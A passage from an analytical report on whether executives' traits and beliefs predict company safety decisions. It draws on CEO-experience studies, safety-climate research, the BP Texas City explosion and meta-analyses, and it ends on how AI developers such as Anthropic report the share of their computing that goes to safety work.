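Researchers have looked for links between company policies and CEOs' birth order, social class, marriages, pilot's licences, and the disasters and recessions they have lived through. Researchers can also choose the ages at which an experience counts, how severe it must be and which policies to examine. If they test 20 experiences against five policies and none of the experiences has any effect, about five of the 100 comparisons will still be statistically significant at the 5% level, and journals are most likely to publish those.

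Another problem is that almost any result has a plausible explanation, since living through a disaster could have frightened CEOs into caution or toughened them into taking more risks. Bernile and colleagues guarded against some of this by trying other cut-offs for the extreme group and by using economic damage in place of deaths, with similar results. They also found the same pattern in debt, credit ratings, loan costs and bankruptcies, but these tend to move together, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

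Later researchers have mostly used the disaster measure to study new outcomes, such as social responsibility, instead of repeating the original test on new CEOs. The disagreement about military service is perhaps the closest thing here to a failed replication.

### Which way spending moves

Experience could predict whether a CEO will spend more or less than other CEOs, or only that the spending will differ. The direction seems most consistent for economic hardship, since growing up in the Depression and starting work in a recession are both associated with less debt. The effect of disasters depends on how severe they were and which policy the researchers examined. Studies of military service disagree about the direction.

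Even a consistent direction does little to predict what one company will do. In Bernile and colleagues' data, debt as a share of assets had a standard deviation of 18.2 percentage points, while the gap between the moderate and extreme groups was 6.8 points. If debt follows a normal distribution and we compare two companies knowing only that one CEO is from the moderate group and the other from the extreme group, guessing that the first company has more debt would be right only about 60 percent of the time.

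Caution about money also differs from caution about accidents, and none of these studies measured spending on accident prevention. The CEOs who started work in a recession borrowed less, but also cut costs and spent less on equipment. At the chemical company, such a CEO might save more cash for a bad year and leave the old pressure vessels in place.

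## Surveys and accident investigations: leadership and safety in hazardous industries

Psychologists and accident investigators have studied safety precautions more directly than researchers who compare CEOs' childhoods or donations. Psychologists count injuries and ask workers how seriously their managers take safety. Accident investigators read a company's budgets and emails after a disaster.

### What workers think management rewards

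Almost every executive claims to put safety first, so researchers survey workers instead. Safety climate is workers' shared view of how much safety really matters at their company compared with other goals, such as output. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea in 1980 with a 40-item questionnaire for workers at 20 industrial organisations in Israel. Workers in the same company largely agreed, and inspectors considered safety programmes more effective at companies with a better climate.

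According to *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, workers judge what behaviour the company expects by what managers reward and support. Suppose the CEO of the chemical company with the old pressure vessels opens every meeting with a talk about safety, but a supervisor who stops the line to check a leak loses a bonus and one who keeps it running gets promoted. Workers will conclude that output comes first, which is the kind of perception a climate questionnaire measures.

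In a 2009 meta-analysis, Michael Christian and colleagues pooled the results of many studies that compared safety climate with workers' behaviour and injuries. Workers' knowledge and motivation best predicted how safely they behaved, while the safety climate in their work group best predicted accidents and injuries.

*The Effect of Safety Leadership on Safety Participation of Employee* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) pooled 35 samples from studies published between 2000 and 2021. Workers voluntarily did more for safety, such as helping colleagues work safely, when their leaders promoted it. Leaders who inspired people had more influence than those who relied on rewards and correction, and passive leaders had none. The link between leadership and voluntary effort was stronger in high-risk industries.

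Such results may overstate leaders' influence, because the same workers often rate both the leader and their own behaviour, and someone who likes the boss may rate both highly. *The Impact of Transformational Leadership on Safety Climate and Individual Safety Behavior* describes a meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke in which safety climate also predicted behaviour measured later. That makes it less likely that good behaviour improved the climate rather than the reverse, but it does not remove the bias from workers rating themselves.

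Injury records avoid this bias but depend on workers reporting their injuries. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Occupational Injury and Illness Recordkeeping and Reporting* (2025) examined the construction of a uranium processing plant in Tennessee. It concluded that the contractor's records were not a reliable guide to the number or severity of injuries, partly because some workers feared retaliation for reporting them. A company with a bad climate may therefore record fewer injuries than one with a better climate, which would make climate look less important than it is.

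### Supervisors and chief executives

Most of this research concerns supervisors, who see workers every day. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, found that the safety climate of the whole company affected workers' behaviour only through the climate in their own group. Safety climate also differed between groups in the same company, because supervisors had some freedom in how they applied company policy. There is also experimental evidence for supervisors' influence. Researchers gave some supervisors feedback from their workers about what the supervisors had been saying on safety. Independent safety audit scores then improved in those supervisors' groups but not in a control group.

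ISHN's *New research links CEO behavior to workplace safety culture, injuries* reports that CEOs in the study *Safety in the C-Suite* affected workers' injuries only indirectly. The data came from 2,714 employees, according to EHS Journal's *New Research*, which lists some of the survey questions, such as whether the CEO gives workers a lot of information about safety and gives safety staff the power they need to do their job. These questions are about visible behaviour, so a CEO could score well on them without believing that an accident is likely, or without paying for new equipment.

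RAND's *The Role of Leadership and Governance in Occupational Safety and Health*, a review of the evidence, links senior managers' visible engagement and steady oversight to fewer incidents. It links overconfidence and a focus on short-term results to more injuries. It also found that studies define "senior manager" inconsistently, so some of this evidence may be about people well below the CEO.

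### Money and injury rates

Companies don't generally track what they spend on safety, so nobody has systematic figures. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) instead tested whether injuries rise when a company is short of money. They matched government injury data to the finances of 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22 percent of its assets, the injury rate at its workplaces was 5.6 percent higher the following year. Injuries were not associated with debt in later years, which is some evidence that injuries were not causing the debt.

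Cohn and Wardlaw do not treat this as strong evidence of causation, because something else may have changed at the same workplaces. They therefore studied three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, the United States temporarily cut the tax on profits that companies brought home from abroad from 35 percent to 5.25 percent.
- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, some companies happened to have large debts falling due.
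- Rising oil prices gave oil producers more cash to spend on their other businesses.

Each of the three tests compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. Injuries broadly fell when cash increased and rose when it decreased, especially at companies with a lot of debt. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces injuries by about 8 to 12 percent. The oil test covers only 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies, but it is unlikely that all three tests are wrong in the same direction.

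Pressure from lenders seems to have a similar effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors pushed them to cut costs.

A boom can make work less safe even though it brings in more money, because it also makes stopping production more expensive. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that when metal prices rose, American metal mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules. Events that gave the mines more cash without making each extra tonne more valuable reduced injuries. At the chemical company, a boom would help pay for new pressure vessels but would also raise the cost of shutting the plant to install them.

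In these studies, injuries changed even though the executives' beliefs may not have. Research on earnings targets bears more directly on executives' priorities. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with those that missed or comfortably beat them. The first group had higher injury rates, which were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Magelssen (2017) puts the difference at roughly 12 percent. Managers who just reach a target have probably strained to do so, and some seem to have accepted more danger to workers to get there, knowingly or not.

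At least one study has linked injuries at a company to its CEO's childhood. The researchers examined more than 500 CEOs of large American companies between 2002 and 2011 (Claims Journal, 2026). They classified CEOs as exposed if their home county was in the top tenth for economic damage from natural disasters when they were between 5 and 15. After adjusting for size, industry, financial pressure and union strength, companies run by exposed CEOs had almost 24 percent fewer injuries (Education News Canada, 2026).

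The direction of the effect fits Bernile and colleagues' finding that CEOs from the worst-hit counties were cautious with money. But the effect is four times as large as the one Cohn and Wardlaw found for a big increase in debt, and it is based on about 50 exposed CEOs. Companies with good safety records may also prefer careful CEOs. Before relying on this result, we would want to see it hold when a company changes from one kind of CEO to the other.

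### Texas City before the explosion

Accident investigators can see budgets, emails and warnings that companies rarely show researchers. One of the best-documented cases is the explosion on 23 March 2005 at BP's Texas City refinery, the third-largest in the United States. Workers restarting a processing unit pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for over three hours without draining any, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed and shot out of an old vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour ignited, killing 15 people in or near temporary trailers and injuring 180 others.

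The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) draws on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries. It is usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, former secretary of state James Baker.

BP's stated goal was "no accidents, no harm to people, and no damage to the environment". Its documents show that spending at Texas City had been falling for years.

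| Spending at the Texas City refinery | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All capital spending | 1992–2000 | −84% |
| Total maintenance | 1992–1999 | −41% |
| Capital spending on safe operation, health and the environment | 1992–2002 | −78% |

Much of this happened under Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP at the start of 1999. BP's chief executive, John Browne, then set a target of cutting cash costs by at least 25 percent in three years. Texas City came close within a year by cutting maintenance, inspection staff, training courses and fire drills. The central training department eventually shrank from 28 people to eight.

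The head of another BP refinery received the same order but considered the cut unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to make it in full. Two managers below the CEO, with the same boss and the same target, used their discretion in different ways, apparently because they judged the danger differently.

In late 2004, after three major accidents at Texas City that year, BP's refining leaders asked for another 25 percent budget cut. The refinery's manager objected and got less than half of the money restored. BP wanted the cut because it had chosen to limit investment in refining, where profits were volatile, not because it lacked money. Texas City made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, more than any other BP refinery.

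BP disputed the role of the cuts. Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast* quotes a spokesman as saying that BP's investigation had not found past budget decisions to be a critical factor or an immediate cause. This is compatible with the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's view that budget decisions were an underlying cause, because an operator overfilled the tower after those decisions had reduced operators' training.

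The Baker Panel did not find enough information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to cut costs, so we can't say whether BP's leaders underestimated the danger or accepted it. The precaution formula has the same ambiguity. BP's governance rules may also have discouraged caution. They prohibited employees from substituting their own attitude to risk for the shareholders', so an executive who was more cautious than the shareholders was not formally free to act on that caution.

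### Why the injury figures looked good

In July 2004, the refinery's managers told BP's head of refining and marketing that their injury rate was the "best ever". The claim was probably accurate, and BP later said injury rates at Texas City had fallen by 70 percent. But injury rates mainly reflect personal safety, such as preventing falls, cuts and vehicle accidents. They do not measure process safety, which is the prevention of rare, large accidents such as fires and explosions. The official American rate also leaves out deaths.

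But leaks and other losses of containment at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The injury rate was the only safety measure that affected staff bonuses in 2003 and 2004, and it counted for 10 percent, compared with 50 percent for cost measures.

Several years without a rare accident are only weak evidence that a plant is safe. Suppose the chance of an explosion is 2 percent a year at one plant, and neglect has raised it to 10 percent at another. The first has a 90 percent chance of getting through five years without an explosion, and the second still has a 59 percent chance. Meanwhile, managers at the second plant can reduce its injury rate every year by enforcing the use of gloves and seat belts. The Baker Panel warned that people "can forget to be afraid" after a long time without an accident.

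After three serious incidents in 2000 at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, the company's engineers had already concluded that injury statistics are a poor guide to process safety. Texas City's process safety manager and two others published the lessons in 2004, but the Chemical Safety Board found that many managers, including top executives, knew little about these lessons.

Reporting within the company made this worse, because each level summarised what it received from below. According to the 2004 refining and marketing report to Browne, safety had really improved, but the report left out the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City that year. This resembles the case of the chemical company whose corrosion readings never get past the head of operations.

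Foley (2007), in *Browne leadership lambasted over Texas safety lapses*, reports the Baker Panel's view that BP might have avoided the safety failings if Browne had led on operational safety as he had on the environment. A CEO's record on climate change may therefore be a poor guide to how they will treat other risks.

Like BP's leaders, many other executives have relied on injury statistics to judge safety. ISHN's *Defensive about safety* describes a survey of 404 senior executives, nearly half of them finance chiefs. Almost two-thirds believed their company was safer than others in its industry, and only 5.8 percent thought it was less safe. Many cited injury numbers or compensation costs as their reason. So large an imbalance looks more like overconfidence, although most companies can be safer than average if a few very dangerous ones pull the average down.

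### Alcoa as a contrasting case

Paul O'Neill, who became CEO of the aluminium company Alcoa in 1987, is the usual example of an executive whose commitment to safety was real. He told investors at the outset that worker safety would be the first priority. Injuries fell sharply in the following years while profits grew, and business schools still teach the case.

At least some of this commitment cost money. Cohn and Wardlaw, citing a case study by Clark and Margolis, report that Alcoa spent $4 million on safety improvements at a single plant in 1988. Other measures were cheap, such as a speed limit of four miles an hour for forklifts on one production floor.

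The case has serious limits as evidence about CEOs. O'Neill approved the $4 million after three fatal accidents at that plant since 1971, and another CEO might have done the same. American injury rates generally fell during the 1990s. People also tell this story because it ended well, and a CEO who made the same speech with no result would not have become famous. Most importantly, the usual evidence of O'Neill's success is a fall in the injury rate, which also fell at Texas City. Alcoa may also have reduced the risk of large accidents, but its injury rate does not measure that risk.

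BP's other refineries are a more useful comparison, because they had the same chief executive and corporate policies as Texas City. The Baker Panel found a very open and trusting atmosphere at Cherry Point, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. These differences cannot be due to Browne's beliefs. They fit Zohar and Luria's finding that climate varies within a company, although here the differences were between whole refineries, some of which had belonged to other companies a few years earlier.

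### What disasters cannot show

Investigators look for what led to an explosion, so they mostly learn about companies where something went wrong. They might find that eight of ten refineries that exploded had cut maintenance. But if eight in ten of all refineries had cut maintenance in those years, knowing about the cuts would not help predict which would explode.

The Baker Panel partly avoided this problem by examining refineries that had not exploded. It found that all five had significant weaknesses in their safety culture and tolerated serious departures from safe practice. It also noted that other companies, like BP, relied on injury rates. Many refineries may therefore have had similar faults but avoided an explosion by luck.

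Hindsight can also make warnings look more precise than they were. A Texas City business plan dated eight days before the explosion contained a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". In the previous 30 years, 23 people had died there. At that rate, the chance of at least one death in 18 months would be about two in three if each death were a separate event. The chance would be somewhat lower because some accidents killed several people. A manager could have made the same prediction in most years and often been right without any disaster.

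This objection doesn't apply to all the evidence, because BP recorded some of it before the explosion and compared Texas City with other refineries. In 2004, Texas City ranked 79th of 82 American refineries for the share of time its equipment was available to run. It also accounted for more than 90 percent of BP's refining losses from process safety incidents in the first part of that year. So Texas City was in worse condition than most refineries, even if nobody could have predicted the explosion in March 2005.

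The refinery's own climate survey was another useful warning. In late 2004, consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. They reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and found that people believed budgets and production mattered more than protection. They also thought the refinery manager was strongly committed to safety, but that the lack of money to deal with severe hazards undermined this commitment. The workers' answers gave a better picture of process safety than the injury rate did, though we can't tell from one refinery how often such surveys raise a false alarm.

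### Budgets, attention and what staff dare to report

An executive who wants fewer accidents can spend more, give the danger more attention, or make it easier for staff to report bad news. At Texas City, spending achieved little without attention to the right dangers. After a 2002 study warned of a possible major accident, managers proposed a five-year, $150 million repair programme. The programme mostly covered infrastructure such as storage tanks and docks rather than the processing units, one of which later exploded.

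Total maintenance spending then rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but a significant part of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. An outsider who saw only the budget might have concluded that BP was taking more precautions. BP also spent money on safety by greatly expanding a programme in which employees watched one another for unsafe behaviour. They recorded 48,000 observations in 2004, but the programme did little to prevent an explosion.

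Bonuses seem to have directed managers' attention. In 2002, the refinery completed 95 percent of its process safety tasks, such as fixing problems found in audits, on schedule. BP removed the on-time completion rate from the bonus formula in 2003, and by 2004 the rate had fallen to 79 percent. The refinery's process safety manager linked the decline to the bonus change, although tight budgets and changes of leadership may also have contributed.

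Staff often did not report problems. In the five years before the explosion, operators had filled the same tower beyond the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, but none reported it. The vent system had released flammable material eight times before, but the refinery investigated only two of these releases as safety incidents. Employees told the consultants that they felt blamed when they were hurt, and the refinery's 2005 plan acknowledged that fear of the consequences kept people from reporting some incidents.

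A good deal of bad news reached senior executives, so fear of reporting cannot be the whole explanation. BP shared the 2002 study with its London headquarters. In February 2005, five weeks before the explosion, refinery managers told two of BP's most senior refining executives about the climate survey, the previous year's deaths and the effects of the budget cuts. According to BP's head of health and safety for refining, the company's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided not to because the injury rate had improved.

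## Meta-analyses: how well executive characteristics predict company decisions

We can learn a good deal about one refinery from BP's records, but an outsider who wants to predict a company's decisions needs to know how closely executives' characteristics and decisions are related across many companies. Researchers estimate this with meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, usually giving larger studies more weight. The result is typically a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship.

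### Five characteristics in 308 studies

*Do CEOs Matter to Firm Strategic Actions and Firm Performance?* (Wang, Holmes and colleagues, 2016) pooled 308 studies of CEOs. It examined how age, tenure, formal education, earlier career experience and "positive self-concept", which covers traits such as overconfidence, relate to companies' strategic actions and later financial performance. Most of the links were statistically significant, and the results generally supported upper echelons theory.

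The links were also very weak. A summary of the project by Wang, *Do CEOs Matter to Firm Performance?*, gives standardised coefficients, which are like correlations with the other factors in the model held constant. A coefficient of 0.07 for education means that a CEO one standard deviation above average in education runs a company that scores 0.07 standard deviations higher on strategic actions.

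| CEO characteristic | Link with strategic actions | Link with later performance |
|---|---|---|
| Formal education | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Positive self-concept | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Length of earlier career experience | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Tenure | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Age | −0.01 | 0.05 |

A company's size, age and current performance explained 3.6 percent of the variance in its strategic actions. Adding all five CEO characteristics raised this to 4.6 percent. Adding them also raised the explained variance in later performance from 11.3 to 13.0 percent. The effective sample was 8,610, large enough for a coefficient of 0.03 to be statistically significant.

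The figures may be low partly because "strategic actions" combines different kinds of decisions. A characteristic associated with more research and fewer acquisitions could appear to have no effect. Wang and colleagues also examined narrower pairs, such as a CEO's experience of a particular task and company actions that match it, and reported important relationships. For the chemical company, it would be better to ask whether years spent running plants predict maintenance spending than whether experience predicts action.

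In most traditional estimates, CEOs account for 10 to 20 percent of the variance in profits, far more than the 1.7 percentage points these five characteristics add. The comparison is rough because Wang's model holds constant current performance, which the CEO has already influenced, but the gap is still wide. Either the usual measures miss most of the differences between CEOs, or much of the CEO effect is luck, as Fitza argues.

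### From a correlation to a prediction

Suppose an analyst picks two chemical companies at random and knows only how their leaders score on some measure, such as concern about accidents. The analyst guesses that the company with the higher-scoring leader spends more on maintenance. If scores and spending follow a bivariate normal distribution (two bell curves linked by a correlation, *r*), the chance that the guess is right is:

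*1/2 + arcsin(r)/π*

The guess is right when the difference between the two leaders' scores has the same sign as the difference between their companies' spending. After suitable rescaling, all the possible pairs of these differences form a round cloud of points. One line through its centre divides the pairs by which leader scores higher, and another divides them by which company spends more. With no correlation, the lines cross at right angles and the guess is right in half of the cloud. A positive correlation tilts one line by an angle of arcsin(*r*), which adds arcsin(*r*)/π to the share of the cloud where the guess is right.

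| Correlation | Share of variance explained | Chance of a right guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.55 | 30% | 68% |

Wang's five characteristics together add one percentage point of explained variance in strategic actions, equivalent to a correlation of 0.10. An analyst who knew all five would therefore predict those actions only slightly better than chance.

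The last row is close to an upper limit. Reaching it would require a single measure that captured everything behind a CEO effect of 30 percent, the highest estimate for social responsibility ratings. No measure of belief is known to come near that. If the CEO effect is really 6.8 percent, the lowest estimate, even a measure that captured all of it would be right only 58 percent of the time.

Predictions are better when the two leaders are very different. If one is from roughly the most worried fifteenth of all leaders and the other from the least worried fifteenth, with scores three standard deviations apart, the chance of a right guess is 58 percent at a correlation of 0.10 and 75 percent at 0.30. But most pairs are much more alike.

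A weak correlation can still involve a lot of money. If maintenance spending has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points of sales, a correlation of 0.10 implies that a leader who scores one standard deviation higher is associated with extra spending of 0.2 percentage points of sales. At a company with sales of $5 billion, that is $10 million a year. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies might also profit from being right 53 percent of the time, though that accuracy is of almost no use to someone who cares about one particular company.

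### Overconfidence and narcissism

Psychological traits might predict company outcomes better than age or education do, since they are closer to what upper echelons theory is about. In *CEO overconfidence and firm performance*, Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2023) pooled 50 samples with 269,512 observations and found an average correlation of 0.10 between a CEO's overconfidence and the company's performance. They raised this to 0.13 to allow for measurement error, assuming a reliability of 0.8 for both variables (0.10 / 0.8 ≈ 0.13). The higher figure estimates how closely the trait itself is correlated with performance, but outsiders have only an imperfect measure of the trait, so 0.10 is the better guide to how well they could predict performance.

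The correlation also varies widely between settings. Miao and colleagues estimated that 80 percent of true correlations lie between −0.07 and 0.32. Even taken at face value, that range implies that a guess based on overconfidence would be right 48 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the setting.

National culture seemed to account for some of this variation. The corrected correlation was 0.15 in more assertive cultures and 0.05 in less assertive ones, and seven other cultural dimensions gave similar contrasts. These eight contrasts are closer to one finding than to eight, because the dimensions divide the samples in nearly the same way, and three of them produced groups of identical size with identical results. The direction of the contrasts fits Crossland and Hambrick's finding that CEOs matter more in individualist countries. Miao and colleagues found no significant difference between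 high- and low-technology industries, but the comparison had only six samples.

Overconfidence was more strongly linked to what companies do than to how well they perform. Its coefficient was 0.20 for entrepreneurial orientation, a company's tendency to innovate, act early and take risks. That corresponds to a guess based on overconfidence being right 56 percent of the time.

A positive link between overconfidence and performance can be consistent with the evidence from banks, where overconfident CEOs had more failures in the crisis years, if the damage is rare. A chemical company that saves $32 million a year by neglecting its pressure vessels will report higher profits every year until one ruptures, and most years in a large sample will pass without a rupture. Average performance is therefore a poor test of whether overconfident CEOs take enough precautions.

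In research on CEO narcissism, the results depend heavily on how narcissism is measured. Three researchers at the Prague University of Economics and Business compared 124 studies and could not determine whether narcissistic CEOs help or harm performance, according to the university's *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*. The abstract of the study, by Honsová and colleagues, reports weak or even negative links between narcissism and performance when CEOs rated themselves, and small positive links when other people rated them. Indirect measures, such as the size of a CEO's signature, gave inconsistent results and may reflect something other than narcissism. Averaging all these measures together would give an estimate that has no clear meaning, even if it is precise.

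### Good works, harm and the board

*CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Ozgen, Sim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent meta-analyses, covering 420 studies. Most of the CEO characteristics examined were significantly linked to responsible actions, such as environmental initiatives, but the links to harmful conduct were less consistent. A CEO's education, for instance, was associated with more responsible actions but not with less harmful conduct.

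Only a CEO's gender, political connections and liberalism were linked in opposite directions to companies' good works and harm. The pattern for liberalism held across many samples, which supports the donation studies. Companies with narcissistic CEOs did more of both good works and harm, and Stevens News' *Are CEO Characteristics Related to a Company's Social Impact?* describes narcissists as "likely to go big in both directions". Companies with long-serving CEOs did less of both.

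Ozgen and colleagues also found that companies that did more good tended to do more harm. The relationship was moderate, and may exist because large companies do more of everything and attract more scrutiny. A net rating such as KLD's, which subtracts harm from good works, would miss a narcissistic CEO's influence on both. The finding also means that a characteristic that predicts generous community programmes may not predict spending to prevent an explosion.

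Boards' characteristics may predict company decisions better than CEOs' do. *Strategic Leaders and Corporate Social Responsibility*, a meta-analysis of 318 samples, found that social responsibility was more strongly related to board characteristics than to executives' characteristics. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky had similarly found that independent directors' politics mattered at least as much as the CEO's. Another meta-analysis, *Using meta-analytic structural equation modeling* (2016), gave more support to the view that top managers' decisions work through the board than to the view that boards affect performance by disciplining managers. But as with employees' politics, the link with boards may look stronger partly because researchers can measure a group more reliably than one CEO.

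The 318-sample study also found that a country's level of managerial discretion made little difference to how strongly leaders' characteristics correlated with social responsibility, which fits the theory poorly. Differences in discretion between industries and between countries did matter in the variance studies. Perhaps discretion increases CEOs' influence in general without making the characteristics that researchers usually measure any more predictive.

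Research on how CEOs influence companies' handling of climate issues lacks comparable pooled evidence. Velte reviewed these studies and found only one earlier meta-analysis, by Bhaskar and colleagues, which covered social responsibility in general.

### Objections and replies

*Metacritiques of Upper Echelons Theory* (Neely, Lovelace and Cowen, 2020) assesses the many published criticisms of upper echelons research and makes recommendations for later studies. The oldest objection, which Markóczy made in the 1990s, is that age, tenure and education are poor proxies for what executives think. The field has since moved towards psychological traits, as the review by Bromiley and Rau shows, but this only partly answers the objection because many of the newer measures are also proxies. Signature size, for example, is little better than age as a measure of what executives think.

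A related complaint is that researchers seldom test how a characteristic leads to a decision. If education improves performance by changing strategic actions, that route contributes only 0.07 × 0.12, or about 0.008, based on Wang's coefficients, compared with a direct link of 0.05. Strategic actions therefore explain little of the association, although the theory says they should explain it. Miao and colleagues found a larger role for entrepreneurial orientation, which accounted for 0.05 of the overall association of 0.13. However, both calculations rely on correlations, which could also arise because bold companies hire confident CEOs.

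That is the selection problem again, and pooling studies doesn't solve it. Averaging 420 studies removes most of the random error, but if every study overstates a link by 0.05 because boards choose CEOs to suit their plans, the average will too. In a 2024 article in *The Leadership Quarterly*, Jost Sieweke and colleagues identify two especially relevant sources of bias in research on the diversity of leadership teams. Something unmeasured may affect both the team and the outcome, or the two may affect each other.

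Selection can even create a link between two characteristics that are unrelated among all managers. Suppose boards appoint cautious managers as CEO only if they are exceptionally able, but will appoint bold managers of ordinary ability. Cautious CEOs will then be more able than bold ones on average, and a researcher who studies only CEOs may conclude that caution improves performance. Statisticians call this collider bias. Frake and colleagues show that it can produce findings that seem to justify promoting fewer women to CEO. They assess several statistical corrections and conclude that none fully solves the problem.

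Selection matters less to someone who only wants a forecast. If a board has decided to replace the old vessels and hires a worried former plant manager as CEO to do it, the CEO's worry predicts the spending without causing it. The forecast fails only if someone uses it to predict what would happen under a different CEO.

Publication bias is also a problem for forecasters. Researchers may not submit weak or unwelcome results, and journals may reject them, so the published average is too high. *Publication Bias in Strategic Management Research* (Harrison, Banks and colleagues, 2017) found that this inflated correlations by 0.00 to 0.19, depending on the topic. The top of that range exceeds a correlation of 0.10, although it may not apply to CEOs' characteristics. Only five of the 124 narcissism studies were unpublished.

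Dalton, Aguinis and colleagues (2011), in *Revisiting the file drawer problem in meta-analysis*, argued that the danger may not be serious. Their results challenged the assumption that meta-analysts work mostly with statistically significant correlations. Their argument is plausible for routine variables. A study of CEOs' education will often report the correlation for age too, whether or not it is interesting, and a meta-analyst can use both. The argument is less reassuring for a trait such as narcissism, which is usually the study's main subject. We therefore think the pooled figures for psychological traits are more likely to be too high than too low.

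### Whether effects shrink in stricter tests

Meta-analyses of simple correlations mostly compare different companies. Stricter studies compare the same company under different CEOs or use exogenous CEO turnover. The two approaches can be compared in several lines of research.

| Subject | Looser comparison | Stricter comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Founder-CEOs and research spending | 4.3 points of assets more than other companies | 2.8 points within the same company, not significant |
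| CEO's politics and social responsibility | 0.154 standard deviations between the two parties' donors | Not significant within the same company |
| Childhood disasters and company debt | 6.8 points between moderate and extreme exposure | 2 points after unplanned CEO changes, just short of significance |
| Change of CEO and investment | Abnormally large changes after dismissals and similar departures | No abnormal change after unrelated departures |
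| CEO effect on social responsibility ratings | 29.8% of the variance | 26.9% after deaths, illness and ordinary retirements |
| Childhood disasters and social responsibility | No difference between companies | Better ratings within the same company |

Four of the six estimates fell substantially, whereas noise alone should raise estimates about as often as it lowers them. Some of the lost significance comes from having fewer cases, and the founder estimate kept about two-thirds of its size. The CEO effect on ratings hardly changed, but the method used to estimate it counts a company's slow drift as the CEO's influence. The last row is the only clear exception to the decline, and it is based on few exposed CEOs.

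The different kinds of evidence are more consistent about the size of executives' effects than about their direction. The gap between the two parties' donors implies that a company with a Democratic CEO would have a better social responsibility rating than one with a Republican CEO about 54 percent of the time, which is close to what the pooled correlations for other characteristics imply. Studies of military service and childhood disasters conflict on whether such experiences make CEOs bolder or more cautious. Evidence about a company's circumstances, such as its cash or expected financial return, is more consistent.

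## What AI developers have disclosed about safety resources

To study whether executives' beliefs predict how much of its resources an AI developer gives to safety, we need a measure of those resources. Companies that train the most capable AI models have published a few figures, but they measure different things. We discuss figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

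Safety allocation here means the share of a developer's staff, money or computing power that goes to safety work. Most of the recent figures are for computing power. Training and running AI models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which outsiders can count more easily than researchers' hours. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

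### What counts as safety, and a share of what

Safety work includes at least four activities. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Misuse filters check whether customers are asking for harmful help, such as with a cyberattack. Monitoring tracks what AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) do inside the company's systems. Security measures are meant to stop outsiders from stealing models and to keep models inside their test environments.

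These activities grow for different reasons. A company that doubles its customers will need roughly twice as much computing for misuse filters, even if its leaders care no more about safety than before. Monitoring grows with the number of agents. Companies have more discretion over alignment research, so we expect leaders' beliefs to show most clearly there. Security depends heavily on staff and money, so a measure of computing may largely miss it.

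The total used to calculate safety's share matters just as much. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of how a developer might report its computing. Research that makes models more capable takes 64 percent, other research 4 percent, misuse filters 4 percent and serving customers 21 percent, while 7 percent is idle. If all the "other research" is safety research, the company has four different safety shares.

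| Counted as safety | Compared with | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All research computing | 5.9% |
| Safety research | All computing | 4.0% |
| Safety research and misuse filters | All computing | 8.0% |
| Safety research and misuse filters | All computing in use | 8.6% |

Counting staff would give yet another figure for safety's share. If 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers work on safety, but each uses half as much computing as the others, safety has 10 percent of the research staff and about 5 percent of the research computing.

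Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research, the work that makes models more capable. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to count doubtful cases as capability research because they want a definition that companies cannot easily get around. A company that adopted their definition might report a smaller share of its work as safety research than before, even if the work itself had not changed.

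### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development computing in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is the closest available figure to a measured safety allocation. The research and development total excludes the computing used to serve customers.

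Our rough guess is that safety research took about 4 percent of all Anthropic's computing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from the company's financial filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of its spending on computing. Our guess assumes that research and development took the other 62 to 73 percent, although some of that must have gone to other things. It also combines a week of chip use with accounts for a longer period, so we would rely on it only for the order of magnitude.

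A single week may also be unrepresentative. Suppose safety work uses 6 of every 100 units of research computing, and one training run uses 40. If the run ends and its chips go to customers for a while, safety's share of research computing rises to 10 percent, although safety work still uses only 6 units.

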